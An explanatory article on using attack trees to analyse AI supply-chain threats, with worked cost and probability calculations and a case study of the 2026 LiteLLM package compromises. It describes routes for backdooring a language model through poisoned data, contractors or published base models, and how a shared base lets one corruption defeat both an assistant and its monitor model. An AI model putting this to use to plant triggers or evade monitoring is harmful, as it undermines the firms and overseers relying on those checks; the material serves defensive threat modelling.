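# Attack trees for AI supply-chain threats: poisoned data, outsourced training and pretrained models

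## What attack trees and AI supply chains are

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Security engineers use attack trees to study anything from safes to election systems. An AI supply chain is the set of data, models, software, services and organisations that go into making an AI system. Attack trees are useful for studying these supply chains because few firms that run an AI model built all of it. The data came from one source, the initial training from another and the final adjustments perhaps from a third. An attacker could corrupt the model at any of these stages, before the firm received it.

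Take a firm whose assistant answers customers' questions. An attacker wants it to work normally until a certain phrase turns up in its input, and then to do something the firm never intended. A small attack tree for that goal:

```
Make the firm's assistant obey a hidden trigger  (AND)
    1. Get a backdoor into the model the firm uses  (OR)
        1.1 Poison the data used for fine-tuning
        1.2 Corrupt the training at an outside contractor
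        1.3 Supply the pretrained model  (AND)
            1.3.1 Publish a model that already has the backdoor
            1.3.2 Have the firm choose that model
    2. Get the trigger into something the assistant reads
```

The top line is the root, the attacker's goal. The lines indented directly beneath a line are its children. A line with no children is a leaf, a step the analyst has decided not to break down further, and this tree has five. The attacker achieves an OR node by achieving any one of its children, and an AND node only by achieving all of them. So the attacker needs both a backdoor in the model and a way to feed it the trigger. The backdoor can come in through data, a contractor or a ready-made model, but publishing a bad model works only if the firm picks it.

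The word in brackets describes how a node's own children combine, and a tree in outline form must make that clear. *Attack Trees* (Shostack, 2014) gives an outline for attacking voting equipment in which "(and)" follows the line "Gather knowledge". A reader cannot tell whether the word joins that line to the next step or describes the lines below it. Some notations also have a sequential AND, whose children must happen in a set order. Node 1.3 could use one, because a model must be published before the firm can choose it.

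### Where the method came from

The AND and OR gates in attack trees come from fault trees, which are used in safety engineering. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the fault tree in 1962 and describes its first successful use, on the Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999) dates it to about 1961 and credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs. The root of a fault tree is an accident, and the lower nodes are the failures that could lead to it. Boeing's rule for choosing between the two gates also works for attacks. If an event would cause the next higher event by itself, the analyst uses OR. Otherwise, the analyst works out which events are necessary and sufficient to cause it and joins them with AND.

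Security researchers borrowed the diagram about thirty years later. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), Weiss introduced "threat logic trees" in 1991, with an example about gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX system, and Amoroso took up the idea in 1994. Weiss's paper was for a conference in Washington (NIST, *Proceedings of the 14th National Computer Security Conference*, 1991). The name "attack trees" first appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998). People often credit the name to Schneier alone, who was one of that paper's authors, because his article *Attack Trees* (1999), in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, made the method popular. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that Weiss had already proposed exactly the same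 formalism and hardly anyone had noticed.

Numbers on a tree can't mean the same thing for attacks as they do for accidents. Boeing's engineers could take a component's failure rate from operating histories or laboratory tests, but an attacker chooses a route depending on money, skill, access and willingness to go to prison. Schneier therefore told analysts to pair the tree with a description of the attacker, because a bored graduate student will probably not try bribery, but organised crime might.

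### What a tree adds to a list of threats

The tree shows how the threats depend on one another, which a list of the five leaves above would not. Step 2 belongs to all three routes, while step 1.1 belongs to only one. A firm that cleans its fine-tuning data perfectly therefore still leaves two routes open. Keeping the trigger out of everything the assistant reads would block all three, but that is rarely possible when customers type the input.

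Schneier's example is a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be installed improperly. Learning the combination has its own children, including bribing the owner. When Schneier marks each leaf as possible or impossible, only cutting and bribery remain possible. He then assigns prices to the leaves, which the article stresses are invented. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the defender pays the person who knows the combination more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes having that person threatened, for $60,000. The defence adds $60,000 to the cost of bribery but only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest such attack, a difference that a checklist with bribery ticked off would not show.

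An analyst can also use a tree to find attack routes by asking at each node whether there is another way to bring it about. But as Shostack observes, nobody can know how many children a node ought to have, so nobody can know when a tree is finished. The tree for the assistant has at least one gap. A backdoor in a pretrained model is useful to the attacker only if it survives any fine-tuning the firm does afterwards, and no leaf covers that.

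### Down the AI supply chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and call the organisation that receives them downstream. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), different teams usually handle the successive stages of a language model's life, and the model is kept in separate storage between stages, where an insider could tamper with it. Most of the definitions that follow come from Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

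The chain begins with data, which developers collect from the web or buy. They collect web data with crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, so whoever owns or can edit the pages controls the content. Bought datasets come from data providers, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides into platforms that gather data from their own users and aggregators that assemble and label large collections. Buyers do not control these sources either. If a vendor changes how it cleans data, or a crawling service changes how it removes duplicates, the change carries into the next dataset, and the buyer will not notice without a record of the source's earlier state.

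In pretraining, a developer trains a model from scratch on a very large dataset. This sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Pretraining is the most expensive stage, and only a few organisations do it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Nearly everyone else starts from the resulting pretrained, or "base", models.

Some base models stay on the developer's servers. Others go to a model hub, a site from which anyone can download models and datasets. The hub's operator sets the rules for publishing, and whoever uploads a model decides what is in the file. The largest hub had about 13 million users in 2025 and held more than two million public models and half a million public datasets, according to Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86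 million of its models and linked fine-tuned models to their parents in "family trees". Unlike an attack tree, which links a goal to the steps for reaching it, a family tree links a model to its descendants. A 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model series from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour. Who controls the work varies more at this stage than at any other. The firm that will use the model may do the work itself, hire a contractor or rent the service from the model's developer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the rental arrangement, in which the firm cleans its own data, uploads it to the developer's infrastructure and pays a fee that typically depends on the volume. The firm controls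 the data, the developer controls the training run, and neither sees all of what the other has done.

People also derive new models in ways that are cheaper than full fine-tuning or that combine several sources:

- An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that someone trains while the base model stays frozen. Its maker controls it, but it works properly only with the exact base model on which its maker trained it.
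- Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them, with no new training. Whoever does the merging picks the ingredients, and the merged model inherits from every one of them.
- Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's developer runs the process and may have no control over the teacher.
- Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The firm that deploys the model can do this, but volunteers often get there first. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and fine-tuning-ready builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives in the Hugging Face report.

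A quantised copy of a model often keeps the original's name even though its numerical behaviour differs, so two firms that say they use the same model may be running different files.

Deployment is the last stage, in which developers combine the model with prompts, document search, outside tools and filters, and release the product to users. The firm that offers the product usually controls how these parts are combined, but does not always control the model. If the firm accesses the model through a provider's API, the provider can replace the model without telling anyone, and the firm cannot go back to the old one.

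Few models pass through all of these stages, and the order varies. For example, a developer can merge two fine-tuned models, distil the result and quantise the student model. The chain also loops, because logs from deployed systems often become training data for later models.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means altering training data or model weights so that the resulting model misbehaves. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance it published in March 2026 with counterparts in seven other countries. An attacker can poison data without access to the model. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI describes an attacker who puts malicious content on web pages and waits for a crawler to collect it.

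Some poisoning makes a model worse, in general or on one kind of input, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching that. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or image pattern chosen by the attacker. It is harder to find because the model performs normally on all other inputs, so it appears to work to a tester who does not know the trigger.

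A backdoor in this sense differs from malicious code in a model file. To share a model, developers serialise it, packing its weights and related parts into a file. Some file formats can also carry program code. If an attacker has added code, it runs on the victim's machine when the victim loads the file, regardless of what the model has learned. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face containing such malicious code. The NCSC's guidance recommends a fairly good remedy, which is to use file formats that hold only weights and cannot execute code.

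Those formats do nothing against a learned backdoor, because a file that contains only weights can still produce a model that misbehaves when triggered. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the difficulty to the fact that nobody can infer a model's behaviour from inspecting its weights alone, whereas an engineer can read a script and work out what it will do. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, confirms that a download matches what the publisher released, but it does not reveal how the publisher trained the model. Attackers can also hide pieces of ordinary malware among a model's weights. This differs from a learned backdoor because the malware is still code, which some program has to reassemble and run before it does harm.

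In the assistant's tree, everything under node 1 involves a learned backdoor. Code that runs when a model is loaded would usually belong to another tree, with a root such as "take over the firm's server". It could also be a fourth child of node 1 if the attacker used it to swap the firm's model for a corrupted one.

### One victim's point of view

Leaf 1.3.1, "Publish a model that already has the backdoor", is a single step from the firm's point of view, but it could involve many steps upstream. For example, someone poisons a dataset, one developer pretrains a model on it, another distils that model, a third merges the distilled model with two others, and a volunteer uploads the quantised copy that the firm downloads. The attacker may never have heard of the firm. The same dataset could also reach the firm twice, once through the pretrained model and once in the data it buys for fine-tuning.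 Branches 1.1 and 1.3 would then not be independent routes, although they appear to be.

Tracing this kind of spread is hard even when nobody is hiding anything. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. The image generator Stable Diffusion used that dataset, as did many derived generators. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list them all.

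A tree may not be the right shape for this problem. Cen and colleagues, who used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors, write that the AI supply chain is "better understood as a network than as a linear chain or tree". But their nodes are suppliers and customers, not steps in an attack, so a tree could still describe one attacker's options within the network. Shostack's complaint about scope is more relevant. Many of the threats that a tree reveals are outside the control of the people who drew it, and for a firm at the end of an AI supply chain that could be most of them. A lineage graph, which records what each model derives from, starts from the sources instead of the victim, but it needs records that may not exist. It is unclear whether a diagram drawn from one victim's point of view can capture damage done several organisations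 upstream.

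## How an AND/OR tree is calculated, and what shared components change

To calculate anything on an attack tree, an analyst has to know which combinations of steps reach the root. Here is the tree for the firm's assistant again, with two steps in place of the single leaf for poisoned fine-tuning data. Each leaf has a short name, a cost to the attacker in thousands of dollars, and the probability that the step succeeds if the attacker tries it. The numbers are invented.

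```
Make the firm's assistant obey a hidden trigger  (AND)
    r: Get the trigger into something the assistant reads        5    0.5
    Get a backdoor into the model the firm uses  (OR)
        Poison the fine-tuning data  (AND)
            d1: Get altered examples into a source the firm uses   15   0.4
            d2: Get them past the firm's checks                    20   0.5
        Supply the pretrained model  (AND)
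            p1: Publish a model that already has the backdoor      40   0.2
            p2: Have the firm choose that model                    10   0.5
        c: Corrupt the training at an outside contractor           60   0.05
```

### The tree as a formula

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define an attack as any set of leaves, whether or not it works. A Boolean function, the structure function, then gives every node the value 1 if that attack achieves it and 0 if not. A leaf has the value 1 when it belongs to the set, and the values of the other nodes follow from the AND and OR rules. For the assistant, the value at the root comes to:

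```
root = r AND ( (d1 AND d2) OR (p1 AND p2) OR c )
```

Six leaves make 64 possible sets, and 23 of them reach the root. Most of the 23 contain wasted effort. An attacker who delivers the trigger, corrupts the contractor's training and also publishes a bad model that nobody picks has succeeded, but the published model contributed nothing. A minimal attack is a successful set that stops working if any leaf is removed, and this tree has three:

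- {r, d1, d2}, through the data
- {r, p1, p2}, through the pretrained model
- {r, c}, through the contractor

An attack is minimal if it fails when any one of its steps is removed. The data attack needs three steps and the contractor attack needs two, but both are minimal.

Extra steps never make an attack fail in a tree of this kind, so a set of steps succeeds exactly when it includes one of the three minimal attacks. Two trees can therefore look quite different and still mean the same thing, provided they have the same minimal attacks. Unfortunately, the usual calculation follows the tree as drawn, so it can give different results for trees that mean the same thing.

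### From the leaves to the root

The most reliable way to find the cheapest attack is to list the minimal attacks and add up the leaf costs in each. The data attack costs 5 + 15 + 20 = 40, the pretrained-model attack 55 and the contractor attack 65. But the list can be long even for a small tree. An AND node over ten OR nodes, each with three leaves, has 30 leaves and 59,049 minimal attacks.

The bottom-up method avoids the list. The analyst starts at the leaves and works up, calculating each node's number only from its children's numbers. For cost, an OR node takes the minimum, because the attacker needs only one child and will choose the cheapest. An AND node takes the sum. By these rules, poisoning the data costs 35, supplying the pretrained model 50 and corrupting the contractor 60. The OR node above them takes the minimum, 35, and the root adds 5 for the trigger, giving 40, the same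 answer as the list.

The answers agree because 5 + min(35, 50, 60) equals min(5 + 35, 5 + 50, 5 + 60). It makes no difference whether the analyst adds the 5 before or after choosing the cheapest route. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues credit Mauw and Oostdijk with the general result that the method works for any pair of operations related in this way, as long as the diagram is a true tree, in which every node has only one parent. The method is also quick, since the analyst visits each node once.

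Probabilities need their own rules. If the steps are independent, an AND node multiplies its children's probabilities. This gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the data route, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the pretrained model and 0.05 for the contractor. An OR node fails only if every child fails, so its probability is 1 minus the product of the failures:

```
OR node:  1 - (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95)  =  1 - 0.684  =  0.316
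Root:     0.5 × 0.316             =  0.158
```

Simply adding the three routes would give 0.35, which is too high because it counts the cases where two routes succeed twice over.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND node works even when the steps are dependent, as long as the analyst uses the chance of the later step given that the earlier one has succeeded. For example, the 0.5 for p2 could be the chance that the firm picks the model once it is on the hub. At an OR node, the routes have to be independent of one another, or the analyst has to know how they are related.

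The cost of 40 and the success probability of 0.158 describe different attacks. The attack that costs 40 uses only the data and succeeds with probability 0.1. To reach 0.158, the attacker must try every step in the tree, at a total cost of 150. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of probability. For the most likely single attack, an OR node takes the maximum of its children's probabilities, which gives 0.1 here. The total probability adds up the probabilities of all successful sets of steps, including sets with unnecessary steps. Which one to use depends on the attacker. A criminal with a small budget will try one route, while a well-funded intelligence service could try all three.

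### Order and defences

A sequential AND does not change the cost, because the attacker pays for the same steps in any order, but it can change the time. Suppose publishing the backdoored model takes three weeks and getting the firm to choose it takes eight. If the two steps could run in parallel, the AND node's time would be the longer of the two, eight weeks. Because publication has to come first, the times add up to eleven weeks.

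When order matters, a set of leaves doesn't fully describe an attack, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also record which steps must finish before which others start. In a sequential AND, every leaf under one child must be finished before any leaf under the next child begins. This excludes some attacks that would work in reality. For example, a sequential AND might have the attacker first build the backdoored model and then both earn a good reputation on the hub and upload the model. A patient attacker could earn the reputation first, but that order doesn't count under this rule. The rule simplifies the calculation, and an analyst who knows about it can usually redraw the node to allow for this.

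Some trees also have defence nodes, which represent the defender's actions and attach to the steps they obstruct. In the formula, a defence appears as a NOT. For example, step d2 succeeds if the attacker gets past the existing checks and a new filter does not catch the examples. If the filter catches them 60% of the time, the probability of d2 falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The probability of the data route then falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and that of the root from 0.158 to about 0.107.

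The firm has cut the risk from the data route by 60% but its overall risk by only a third, because the other two routes are unchanged. The same effect appears in Schneier's safe example, where the attacker turned to another route when bribery became expensive. But the calculation here keeps the attacker's efforts fixed. A real attacker who learned about the filter might put more work into the pretrained model, and the analyst would then have to revise the leaves. A filter equally good at keeping out the trigger would cut the root value by the full 60%, to about 0.063, because every minimal attack contains r.

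### When two branches share a part

The bottom-up rules depend on every node having a single parent. Even a harmless change to the drawing can break this. An analyst could decide to show the assistant's three attacks separately, with the trigger step repeated under each:

```
root = (r AND d1 AND d2) OR (r AND p1 AND p2) OR (r AND c)
```

The minimal attacks are the same, so the threat is the same, but the bottom-up probability rises from 0.158 to 0.166. The OR rule combines the three branches' new probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 as if the branches were independent. They aren't, because all three depend on the same trigger and fail if it never reaches the assistant.

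An error of 0.008 hardly matters when the leaves are guesses, but sharing can do far more damage under an AND node. Suppose the firm worries about a backdoor in its assistant and adds a second model as a monitor, which reads the assistant's output and blocks anything suspicious. The attacker must now corrupt both models. But the firm built both from the same pretrained base, and a backdoor in the base would reach both. (Whether it would survive the fine-tuning is a separate question. Assume here that it does.)

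```
Corrupt both models  (AND)
    Corrupt the assistant's model  (OR)
        b: Corrupt the common base                       40   0.1
        m1: Corrupt the assistant's model separately     30   0.05
    Corrupt the monitor  (OR)
        b: Corrupt the common base                       40   0.1
        m2: Corrupt the monitor separately               30   0.05
```

The tree has four leaves but only three different steps, because b appears twice. A step that appears more than once is called a shared node. Working from the bottom up, an analyst would give each OR node a cost of min(40, 30) = 30 and a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The AND node would then have a cost of 30 + 30 = 60 and a probability of 0.145 × 0.145, or about 0.021.

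Both results are wrong. The attacker can corrupt the base once for 40 instead of spending 60. Corrupting the base succeeds with probability 0.1 and compromises both models. If it fails, the attacker needs both separate corruptions to succeed, which adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, so the true probability is about 0.102.

| | Cheapest attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with no monitor | 30 | 0.145 |
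| With the monitor, calculated bottom-up | 60 | 0.021 |
| With the monitor, true values | 40 | 0.102 |

The monitor raises the cost of an attack by a third and removes about 30% of the risk. The bottom-up calculation overstates both effects, showing a doubled cost and an 85% reduction in risk. Its figures would be correct if the monitor came from an unrelated base with the same costs and probabilities. Switching to such a base would therefore reduce this firm's risk from 0.102 to 0.021.

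Double counting makes the calculated cost wrong. At each OR node, the analyst compares only that node's children and can't see that corrupting the base would also satisfy the other branch. The base's cost of 80 is therefore counted once for each model, which makes two separate corruptions at 60 each look cheaper. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with the same structure, AND(OR(a, b), OR(b, c)), where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The bottom-up method picks b in both branches and adds its cost twice, giving 4. The attacker needs b only once, so the true cost is 2.

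Multiplying 0.145 by 0.145 gives the wrong probability because the monitor's corruption is not independent of the assistant's. When the assistant's model is corrupt, the most likely reason is that the base model it shares with the monitor is corrupt, and in that case the monitor is corrupt too. Safety engineers call a shared source of failure like this a common cause.

In a tree with only AND and OR nodes, the bottom-up cost can be too high but never too low, because it is always the cost of some attack that works, possibly with certain steps counted more than once. The error in the probability depends on where the branches that share a component meet. The bottom-up figure is too high if they meet under an OR node, as with the repeated trigger, and too low if they meet under an AND node. In a large tree, the two errors can partly cancel. The underestimate is a problem for defenders because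 trees represent layers of protection with AND nodes. The more a firm relies on a second safeguard to back up the first, the more a hidden common cause will make the tree understate the probability of a successful attack.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method still works with shared nodes for a quantity if combining a number with itself leaves it unchanged and unnecessary steps never improve an attack's score. For example, counting a step with a value of 3 twice still gives 3 when the method takes the maximum, but gives 6 when it adds.

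| Quantity | OR node | AND node | Right with shared nodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an attack possible? | any child | all children | Yes |
| Lowest skill the attacker needs | minimum | maximum | Yes |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum | Yes |
| Shortest time, one step after another | minimum | sum | No |
| Lowest cost | minimum | sum | No |
| Probability of the likeliest single attack | maximum | product | No |
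| Probability that any attack succeeds | 1 − product of failures | product | No |

An analyst who has little confidence in the numbers may therefore do better to mark each leaf as possible or impossible, or to rank the skill it needs. These ratings are less precise, but a shared component can't distort them.

### Getting the right answer, and how hard that is

The monitor's tree is easy to repair by hand. Either the attacker corrupts the base, or the attacker corrupts both models separately:

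```
Corrupt both models  (OR)
    b: Corrupt the common base
    Corrupt each model separately  (AND)
        m1: Corrupt the assistant's model separately
        m2: Corrupt the monitor separately
```

Every leaf now appears once, and the bottom-up rules give the correct 40 and 0.102. This repair is not always possible. If the firm ran three models and acted on a majority vote, the attacker would have to corrupt any two of them, and no AND/OR tree can express that without repeating a leaf.

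The general remedy of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues is to turn the tree into a binary decision diagram. This is a kind of flow chart that takes the leaves in a fixed order, with one yes-or-no question for each. For the monitor:

```
Has the attacker corrupted the base?
    yes: the attack succeeds
    no:  Has the attacker corrupted the assistant's model separately?
        no:  the attack fails
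        yes: Has the attacker corrupted the monitor separately?
            no:  the attack fails
            yes: the attack succeeds
```

No path through the chart passes the same leaf twice, so the calculation never counts a leaf twice. To find the cheapest attack, the analyst gives "succeeds" a cost of 0 and "fails" an infinite cost, then works back up. The value at each question is either the value of the "no" branch or the value of the "yes" branch plus the cost of the step, whichever is smaller. This gives 30 for the question about the monitor, 60 for the assistant's model, and min(60, 40) = 40 for the base. To find the total probability, the analyst counts "succeeds" as 1 and "fails" as 0, then averages the branches at each question, weighted by the chance of each answer. The result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0025, again about 0.102.

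The diagram also shows that the second-cheapest attack costs 60. The firm needs that figure if it is considering protecting the base, because the cheapest attack would cost 60 if that protection were perfect.

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The order of the questions can greatly affect the size, and finding the best order is itself a hard problem, although rules of thumb exist. In practice the diagrams are often compact, and an analyst can also keep them small by treating separately any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its top node. In the assistant's tree, the bottom-up rules are enough for the data route, and only the parts with shared components need a diagram.

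No method is likely to be fast on every tree. In *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Budde and Stoelinga (2021) first published a theorem that finding a successful attack with the fewest leaves is NP-hard when branches can share parts, even if the tree has only AND and OR nodes. Finding the cheapest attack is at least as hard, because the two problems are the same when every leaf costs 1.

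The proof turns satisfiability, a logic problem, into an attack tree. One way to do this starts with a puzzle that has, say, 50 yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each met by any one of several answers. Each variable gets two leaves, one for "yes" and one for "no". The root is an AND node whose children are all OR nodes. There is one OR node for each variable, with its two leaves as children, and one for each condition, with the answers that would satisfy it as children. Any successful attack needs at least 50 leaves, one for each variable, and an attack with exactly 50 exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A quick way of finding smallest attacks would therefore be a quick way of solving every such puzzle. The tree needs shared leaves because the same answer has to count towards several conditions.

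If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An algorithm could still be far faster than exponential without being polynomial, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues overstate this when they write that one "cannot hope for faster algorithms" than theirs.

A laptop can try every set of leaves in a tree of ordinary size, since twenty leaves make about a million sets. The computational hardness matters more for very large trees, such as those that software might generate from a lineage graph. Trees that combine shared steps with sequential AND nodes are more difficult to handle, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left an efficient method for them as an open problem. Such trees can even be contradictory, because a step that lies under both children of a sequential AND would have to finish before it starts.

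All of these methods also require the analyst to know that a node is shared. If the tree has one leaf called "corrupt the assistant's base" and another called "corrupt the monitor's base", and nobody has noticed that the bases are the same, a binary decision diagram will give the same incorrect 0.021 as the simple rules. Shared nodes are harder to notice when the firm cannot see the components upstream.

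### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of it twice, and a shared component was central to both attacks.

The trouble in March began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build software. Aqua Security, Trivy's maker, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers stole a privileged access token from the project in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the credentials they still had to publish a malicious release and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's component for automated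 builds. Projects that requested a version by one of these labels received the attackers' code, which stole credentials before running the real scan, so nothing looked wrong.

LiteLLM's build system was one of those that ran the altered scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three contributing factors. The build did not pin Trivy, meaning that it did not insist on one exact version. All the steps of the build shared one environment. And the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were sitting in that environment. As a tree:

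```
Publish malware as LiteLLM, March 2026  (sequential AND)
    1. Take control of Trivy's releases
    2. Have LiteLLM's build fetch the altered Trivy
    3. Read the release credentials from the shared environment
    4. Upload a malicious package with those credentials
```

This is a minimal attack, so blocking any one step would have stopped it. Pinning Trivy to an exact copy of the code would have blocked step 2, and running the scanner in isolation would have blocked step 3. LiteLLM has since started doing both. Trivy is awkward to place in such a tree because an analyst would normally draw it as a defence node, but in this attack it was the entry point.

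On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, which searched victims' machines for passwords and keys. Accounts of how far they spread differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The research company FutureSearch put it at 46 minutes and, as Willison (2026) reports, counted 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures probably deserve the most weight, because it runs the index and handled the quarantine. It also estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pins the versions it installs.

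Many victims would not have had LiteLLM in their attack trees. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. FutureSearch notes that packages that depended on one of those packages were also exposed.

But LiteLLM may not have been the most important shared node. The same exposure through Trivy also led to malicious releases of another package, telnyx. In August the security company SOCRadar published an analysis of stolen data from more than 2,500 organisations, 95% of which appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. If that is right, most of the victims lost their credentials further upstream, most likely through Trivy. The numbers are uncertain because research groups' estimates of the scale "vary considerably", according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain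 Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. A tree with LiteLLM as the common leaf would have stopped one step too soon. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that Australian police charged two men in August over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group blamed for the campaign.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor, which provides training data to major AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM attack, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The attack involved theft rather than poisoning, and the malware was unrelated to learned backdoors, but stolen credentials could help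 an attacker with several leaves of the assistant's tree, including altering data at a supplier and tampering with training at a contractor. If the firm's data supplier and its contractor both used LiteLLM, routes that look separate in the tree would have had a common cause.

The October compromise is even closer to the monitor example. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces three stolen GitHub tokens and the malicious release of 21 October to that key. The release stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

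*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Separate approval is supposed to be an AND node, because a thief who can submit code should still need someone else to accept it. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 20 chance of obtaining the means to do each. If the two are independent, multiplying gives a 1 in 400 chance of obtaining both. If one leaked key provides both, the chance is still 1 in 20. Controls that can be bypassed with the same key are therefore not independent, although LiteLLM's first incident report, which Martin quotes, refers to "multiple independent security controls".

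After the March attack, LiteLLM had adopted a publishing method recommended by PyPI that replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. The method also produces attestations, which are signed statements that let users notice when a release didn't come through the project's usual process. This would help against an attack like the one in March, when the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline and uploaded their packages directly, but in October the malicious package came out of the pipeline itself.

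## Published attack trees for software and AI supply chains

Analysts rarely have to start an attack tree from scratch. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) contains a tree of 107 ways to get malicious code into open-source software. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) has three trees for a healthcare assistant built on a language model, and *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) has several for a personal AI agent.

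| | Ladisa and colleagues | Nagaraja and Bahsi | Van hamme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Victims run malicious code from an open-source project | Interference with medical care, leaked records or lost access (one tree each) | A specific harm to one asset, such as theft of customer data |
| Gates | OR only | OR, AND, sequential AND | OR, AND |
| Numbers on leaves | None | Vulnerability scores | Low, moderate or high |
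| Evidence offered | Literature review, surveys of 17 experts and 134 developers | Case study | Case study |

None of these trees has "get a corrupted model to the victim" as its root. An analyst who wants such a tree has to adapt one built for another goal, and some of that tree's design choices will not suit AI.

### The tree for open-source software

Ladisa and colleagues started from a tree by Ohm and colleagues with 19 attack vectors, meaning ways of carrying out the attack. To extend it, they reviewed 183 scientific works along with blog posts and incident reports, and they linked the vectors to 94 real attacks and vulnerabilities. The top of their tree, in simplified wording, is:

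```
Get malicious code into open-source software that others run  (OR)
    Create and advertise a new malicious package
    Publish a package whose name resembles a legitimate one
    Subvert a legitimate package  (OR)
        Insert code into its source
        Insert code during its build
        Distribute a malicious version
```

The branch for subverting a legitimate package is much larger than the others. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account or break into a system at any of the three stages, so those steps appear several times.

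One node refers back to the root. An attacker can compromise a maintainer's computer through a malicious open-source component, such as a code editor plugin, and getting that plugin onto the computer is itself an open-source supply-chain attack. The March compromise of LiteLLM was similar, but it came through the Trivy scanner instead of a plugin. Each pass through the loop concerns a different project, so to calculate anything, an analyst would have to copy the whole tree for each project and decide where to stop.

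In the 2021 surveys, the researchers asked the experts to sort attack vectors under the tree's top-level branches before seeing the full tree, and 234 of the 311 placements (75%) matched it. Twelve of the 17 experts agreed that the tree was complete. Fifteen found it useful for understanding where open-source software is open to attack. The tree doesn't include costs, and only five experts found it useful for understanding attackers' costs and benefits.

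This is more outside checking than either AI project in the table reports, but the experts rated a draft that the researchers then revised. The sample also probably favours people who already thought about the problem in similar terms, because the first invitations went to authors of the papers under review and to the researchers' own contacts, who passed them on.

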